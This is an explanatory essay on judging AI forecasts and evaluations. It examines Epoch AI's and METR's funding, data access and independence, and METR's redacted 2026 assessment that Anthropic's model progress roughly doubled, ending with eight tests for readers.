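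Other companies' overall scores are somewhat reassuring. On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, according to OpenAI figures that Vellum reprinted. Those scores correspond to 40 and 36 of the 41 private problems. Anthropic has no access to the problems, so a strong model doesn't need access to solve most of them.

A holdout set also can't detect every benefit of access. OpenAI could use FrontierMath to choose between training methods without training on any of its problems. Its models would get better at mathematics in general, so their scores on the held-out problems would rise too. OpenAI has denied doing this for o1 and o3.

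### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell every future contributor about industry funding and access to data, and not to release a benchmark without naming its funders. It also promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the benchmarks or by selling access to any company that wants it.

Epoch AI seems to have kept its promises about disclosure. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has a notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. When xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4, Epoch disclosed the payment, did not sign a non-disclosure agreement and published the model's Tier 4 score of 2%. Publishing such a low score for a paying client is better evidence of independence than a policy statement.

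Equal access is harder to check. For example, Epoch worked on a solution-checking program for OpenAI, but its list of clients doesn't show whether other companies can get the program on the same terms.

### Who pays whom

Epoch AI and METR both publish their sources of income, but they have very different rules about AI companies:

| | Epoch AI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Coefficient Giving; also the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences | The Audacious Project, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and many others |
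| AI companies | Paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic | No money, but free use of models |
| Governments | Paid work for the EU AI Office and British bodies | A contract with the EU AI Office and support from the AI Security Institute |
| Investors | Paid work for Bridgewater and Sequoia | None listed |

Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the donations whose amounts Epoch AI discloses. Coefficient's October 2026 grant is about four and a half times what Epoch spent in 2025. This funding makes Epoch less dependent on AI companies, but it also means Epoch relies more on a single funder.

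Epoch doesn't publish what its clients pay, so outsiders can't tell how much it would lose if an AI company stopped hiring it. One LessWrong commenter used Epoch's job adverts to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. That would be between a tenth and a half of Coefficient Giving's 2024 grant to Epoch. Epoch wasn't always clear about this income when it asked for donations. A critic on Manifund complained that it had listed "service agreements with collaborators" among its sources without saying that some of those collaborators were AI companies.

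Epoch says it cares deeply about full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also holds shares in AI and chip companies as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that it will have more to spend if AI takes off, which is when Epoch's work would matter more. But this means Epoch gains when investors become more optimistic about AI, and its own reports could contribute to that optimism.

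METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR still gets what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies, and if one of them stopped providing these, METR would have to pay for tokens or do less research.

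Some groups that cite one another also have financial ties. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences support both Epoch and METR, and the EU AI Office pays both. METR has paid Epoch to build a benchmark, and Stanford's AI Index has commissioned research from Epoch. Coefficient Giving's chief executive cited Epoch's capability index in his annual letter, and seven months later Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Epoch.

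A funder can skew a field without interfering in any report. Suppose ten honest groups study AI progress, and five conclude that it is fast and five that it is slow. A funder who believes it is fast renews the grants of four of the first five and one of the others. After a few years, most of the surviving groups will agree with the funder, and readers may mistake this for independent confirmation. Coefficient Giving commissioned research from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel expects AGI much later than the AI Futures Project does, so it has at least not ignored the slower view.

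### Where staff come from and go

Besiroglu was one of the four Epoch staff who had left by June 2025 to found Mechanize, a company that creates data for automating work. Epoch researchers learn a lot about which tasks AI still fails at, and that knowledge is commercially useful to such a company. There is no sign that the founders misused anything. Epoch AI says it might negotiate a deal at a fair price when departing staff want to make money from work they did there. Such a deal would protect Epoch's finances, but contributors who thought they were helping to inform the public might still object.

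People also move from AI companies to these groups. Experience like Kokotajlo's at OpenAI helps forecasters understand how the companies work, but it can also leave them with loyalties or grudges. Others move between funders and the groups, such as Ajeya Cotra, who wrote her Biological Anchors report at Open Philanthropy and is now at METR.

Researchers' future job prospects may affect their independence more than their past jobs do. Barnes described AI companies' pay as "skyrocketing" and said it made recruiting harder for METR. A researcher assessing a company may therefore know that it could offer her much more money next year. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its assessments of companies. It would be useful for those disclosures to include any job talks with the company.

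### Neutral analysts and open advocates

Epoch makes no policy recommendations, although its staff may give personal opinions. The AI Futures Project publishes recommendations alongside its forecasts. In their November post, Lifland and colleagues wrote that if a superhuman AI researcher was coming in 2027, it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. They wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. METR is somewhere in between, since it has sent the US government suggested priorities for its AI action plan but mainly produces measurements.

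When a group takes no position on policy, people who disagree about policy can all use its numbers. A senator who opposes regulation has little reason to trust a forecast from people campaigning for a pause, even if it is sound. But a group that makes no recommendations can still have strong views, and these may influence which questions it studies. Readers of an advocate's forecast at least know which way it might lean. Forecasters who believe a disaster is close also have good reason to say what should be done about it.

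One sign that a policy aim has biased a forecast is that nearly all of the forecaster's judgment calls favour the policy. If ten choices could each reasonably go either way, at least nine would favour the policy by luck only about 1% of the time. However, someone who honestly believes progress is fast will also make many of these choices the same way, so a lopsided count is a reason to rerun the forecast with different choices and see how far the predicted date moves.

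Another sign that a group lacks independence is that it publishes only results that help its case. The AI Futures Project does well on this measure. In December 2025 it moved its forecast dates several years later, which weakened the argument for urgent action, and its November post includes a method that points to mid-2028.

However, the authors said they wanted to publish the November post quickly and that its modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that these would undermine the main conclusions. The group already favoured an international agreement before this forecast, so the recommendation may not have come from the new numbers. Readers could ask the authors which forecast date would make them stop calling for a pause.

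### Seeing more and publishing less

Epoch and METR also have to choose between access and openness. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence. In return, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published, although METR says the companies had no editorial control.

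METR acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were cut from the public version without notice, and that its need for good working relationships with the companies made it more reluctant to challenge their redactions. It also offered them a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without the public finding out. If the companies with the worst results used such an option, the remaining companies' results would make the industry look safer than it is.

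Suppose there are ten pieces of evidence about a model, five reassuring and five worrying. An outsider finds three and publishes them all. An insider sees nine, but the company lets it publish only four reassuring ones and one worrying one. The insider's readers get more evidence, but 80% of it is reassuring. The insider can correct this impression by giving an overall judgment based on all nine. An insider's independence matters even more than an outsider's, because readers have to trust the insider's judgment without being able to check it, as they do where Anthropic redacted METR's report on the company's pace of progress.

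A company that grants access voluntarily also gains leverage over the evaluator, who may soften criticism to be invited back. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early tests with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal and said evaluators needed formal arrangements and access commitments. A multi-year right of access would help if the company couldn't cancel it over a bad report.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which apply to METR's own funding and relationships with AI companies as well as to company secrets. Outsiders therefore can't assume that METR's public list of donors and partners is complete.

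Groups that test a model before release can sometimes publish their results. Epoch had earlier worried about non-disclosure agreements, but it tested GPT-5.4 before release and published the scores, including separate results for held-out problems and the rest. The model had set a record, though, so OpenAI had little reason to object. Publishing a pre-release evaluation that embarrassed the company would be stronger evidence of independence.

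## How can a reader judge a report or forecast?

A reader usually can't repeat an analysis group's measurements, and she may have to wait years to find out whether its forecast was right. She can learn a lot sooner by asking eight questions:

1. Could the claim turn out to be wrong? "AI is transforming research" fits almost any data, so it tells her little. "Scores on this index have risen twice as fast since last October" could be false.
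2. Can outsiders see the data and the method? If they can't repeat the calculation, only the group itself can find its mistakes.
3. Does the stated uncertainty include the analyst's own choices? An error range often covers only noise in the data, while a different choice of curve can move the result further than the noise does.
4. Do other measures agree? Two measures that use different data are less likely to share a flaw than two that use the same data.
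5. What conditions does the result depend on? Someone who leaves out "if nobody slows development" makes a bolder forecast than the forecaster did.
6. Who paid, and who could cut the text? A company that can delete evidence can change a reader's impression without adding a false word.
7. Does the group have a scored record? Its past scores show how far to trust its next forecast.
8. Does the group correct its errors in public? Every group makes mistakes, so one that never announces any probably isn't looking for them or isn't telling.

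METR's assessment of Anthropic is hard to judge by these tests because outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it, yet it led many forecasters to change their predicted dates.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models.

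METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it, a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

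METR combined this figure with the interviews and with evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though some disagreed. The team added that it wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Compute could still have contributed to progress. If a company's training compute grew fourfold every year, that would help every year but couldn't explain why progress suddenly sped up.

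METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI mostly assisted the researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

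### What "twice as fast" covers

METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes as tasks that a computer can grade automatically or with the help of a language model. One example is fixing a program so that it passes a set of tests. METR was unsure how far the acceleration extended to less well-specified work, such as deciding which of 50 possible experiments deserves a month of computing time.

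"Twice as fast" also describes how quickly scores are rising, so it doesn't mean that the models are twice as good or come out twice as often. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If that were still true and AECI points were the same size, the time horizon would have grown eightfold a year at the old pace and more than 50-fold at the new one. Neither assumption is safe, but the calculation shows why forecasters reacted so strongly to a doubling of the pace.

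Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with an emoji and little thought, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. For example, if an experiment takes four days to program and six to run, making the programming 12 times as fast with AI cuts the total from ten days to about 6.3, which is only about 1.6 times as fast overall. If the idea behind the experiment was bad, the company's only gain is finding that out sooner.

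METR had reason to be wary of such answers. In its own experiment, programmers had overestimated how much AI helped them. In May, METR (2026) had also reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### Checking the claim from outside

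Anyone with the AECI scores could check METR's claim about benchmark progress, because it specifies a measure, a company and a date when the trend changed. The claim about AI's share is much harder to test, because that would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without AI.

Outsiders can check a group's results when they have the data, as with METR's work on time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results, allowing for more uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A reader can therefore rely on METR's trend more than on its figure for any one model. ErnestScribbler also identified a bias that could change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data to test it.

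Nobody outside can do the same for the Anthropic assessment. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. dprkay reports that the public version gives one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Readers know that at least one insider favoured a cause other than AI, but they can't judge the explanation.

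The AECI chart held up when dprkay redrew it in several ways. A one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, fitted the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump as the only explanation, but this version also includes a faster trend. dprkay still thought that Anthropic's current pace was probably about double the old one, and that it had been closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

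### Which range to quote

Brinsa notes that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for METR's choice of which models to include in the fit. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

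The difference between these figures is large:

| Analysis | Pace compared with before | Progress in a year, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 13 |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 23 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 35 |

At the top of the table, Anthropic gained only about one extra month in a year. METR offered two possible reasons for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look bigger than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which could make a comparison that includes those rivals misleading.

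To its credit, METR published the alternatives, and its own looser range of 1.3 to 3 covers nearly all of them. A reader should quote that range rather than the 95% interval, which looks more scientific but addresses a narrower question.

### Other measures

Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had already given a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The two figures agree fairly well, but both come from Anthropic's data, so a flaw in the company's benchmarks would affect each of them. Bot Mutiny adds that METR considered those benchmarks increasingly saturated.

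Epoch's public index provides a more independent check. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is visible there too, without any internal data. But OpenAI's models had begun improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models had not sped up then, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

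This serious rival explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, but it doesn't fit METR's guess that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. If AI agents can double a company's pace, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, because it also uses them heavily.

AI progress seems to have sped up only a little. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November, and iXBT gives some of the figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, the best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's estimate for the period since late 2024 was 14 points a year, so the increase was about 17%. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the two indexes differ, but the increase is far less than a doubling.

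Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had gone from completing 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March to completing 46%, although staff may have changed which tasks they gave them. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months to keep the best coding agents. So researchers can find AI extremely valuable while the company's benchmark progress hardly speeds up. This weakens the case that heavy use of AI by itself explains a doubling, but it doesn't refute METR's estimate, since Anthropic may have better models or use them better.

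METR's later work does not settle the matter. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of models anyone can use were also getting harder to measure.

### The conditions, and what happened to them

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled, from 15 to 29 points a year, depends on the period it used for comparison. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20 points a year, 29 is only about 1.5 times normal.

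Projecting the doubling into the future depends on further conditions. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. It also described its supply of information as "relatively narrow" and said Anthropic had refused a few of its requests.

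Most of these conditions were missing from the top of the news stories. The Indian Express headed its first takeaway "Pace of progress has doubled". ETV Bharat opened by saying Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Infobae wrote in its headline that Anthropic's models were advancing at double their earlier speed. All three gave some of the limits METR had stated further down, but a reader who stopped after the first lines would not have learned that the doubling applied to well-specified tasks.

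Forecasters went further than METR. The AI Futures Project converted the estimate into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 and moved its dates. Zvi reported that Ajeya Cotra, after reading her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. In the following weeks, the OpenAI board member Paul Christiano, speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones called the idea of a government falling that soon an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. It also quoted a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who thought METR's report was "missing too much".

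METR had published no forecasts for future models. A reader who sees a forecast based on METR's measurements should separate what METR measured from what the forecaster added.

### Who could cut the text

As in its other work with AI companies, METR accepted free tokens but no payment, and it used the tokens mostly for data analysis. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it.

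An earlier Anthropic report shows why it matters who controls the text. The public version of its August risk report described the boost from AI as significant but short of a doubling. According to Brinsa, METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. The public sentence was true, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number. Anthropic had some reason for caution, because it thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

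METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, so the wording mattered.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the November redactions. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He called this a trade-off, thought Anthropic had made the right decision, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

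The second reason is a good reason to hide a training method that works. It is probably weaker for a rough figure, such as how much AI had sped up one stage of training, because a rival would learn much less from it. Outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction was made for commercial or safety reasons, since both are reasons to withhold information.

METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", given how much was at stake. Readers can't guess which way the redactions skew the report, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had a reason to look like it was progressing fast to investors, but also a reason to look safe to regulators. Zvi thought METR was hinting that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence. He also liked the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that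 legislators could read the full report without it going to Anthropic's competitors.

METR disclosed two other problems. Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team also received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, and METR now requires anyone in this position to step aside.

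### Record and corrections

METR has no scored record of estimates like this one, and the assessment contains no forecasts, so readers will have little to score later. It could have predicted that Anthropic's best AECI score would rise by 14 or 15 points in six months if the new pace continued, compared with about eight at the old pace.

METR's record on corrections is better. When it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. It explained the differences in an appendix and told readers to start with the original, which was more critical. A group that wanted to please Anthropic could have published only the updated review.

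METR also listed reasons its November estimate could be too high or too low. But if it misread a redacted chart, only METR or Anthropic can discover the mistake.

### The verdicts

| Test | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Could it be wrong? | Pass for benchmark progress, fail for AI's 80% share |
| Open data and method? | Fail |
| Uncertainty includes the analyst's choices? | Pass for the range of 1.3 to 3, fail for the 95% interval |
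| Other measures agree? | Partly: they support a speed-up at Anthropic, but not its size or cause |
| Conditions clear? | Pass, though many retellings dropped them |
| Payment and control of the text? | Pass on payment and disclosure, fail on control |
| Scored record? | None yet for this kind of estimate |
| Public corrections? | Good record, but outsiders can't check the redacted parts |

A reader with ten minutes should first check what the group measured and under what conditions, since the summary usually gives both. In this case, the doubling concerns well-specified tasks at one company. Next, the reader should check who could cut text from the report. METR put its redaction notice at the top of the page, so this is easy to find.

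She should spend the rest of the time looking for a measure from someone with different data. On 5 November she would have found little beyond Epoch's index, but two weeks later she could have found OpenAI's much smaller increase. If she has another hour, she should look for the results under other analysis choices, especially if the headline number will affect a decision, because a plan that makes sense at 1.9 may not make sense at 1.4.
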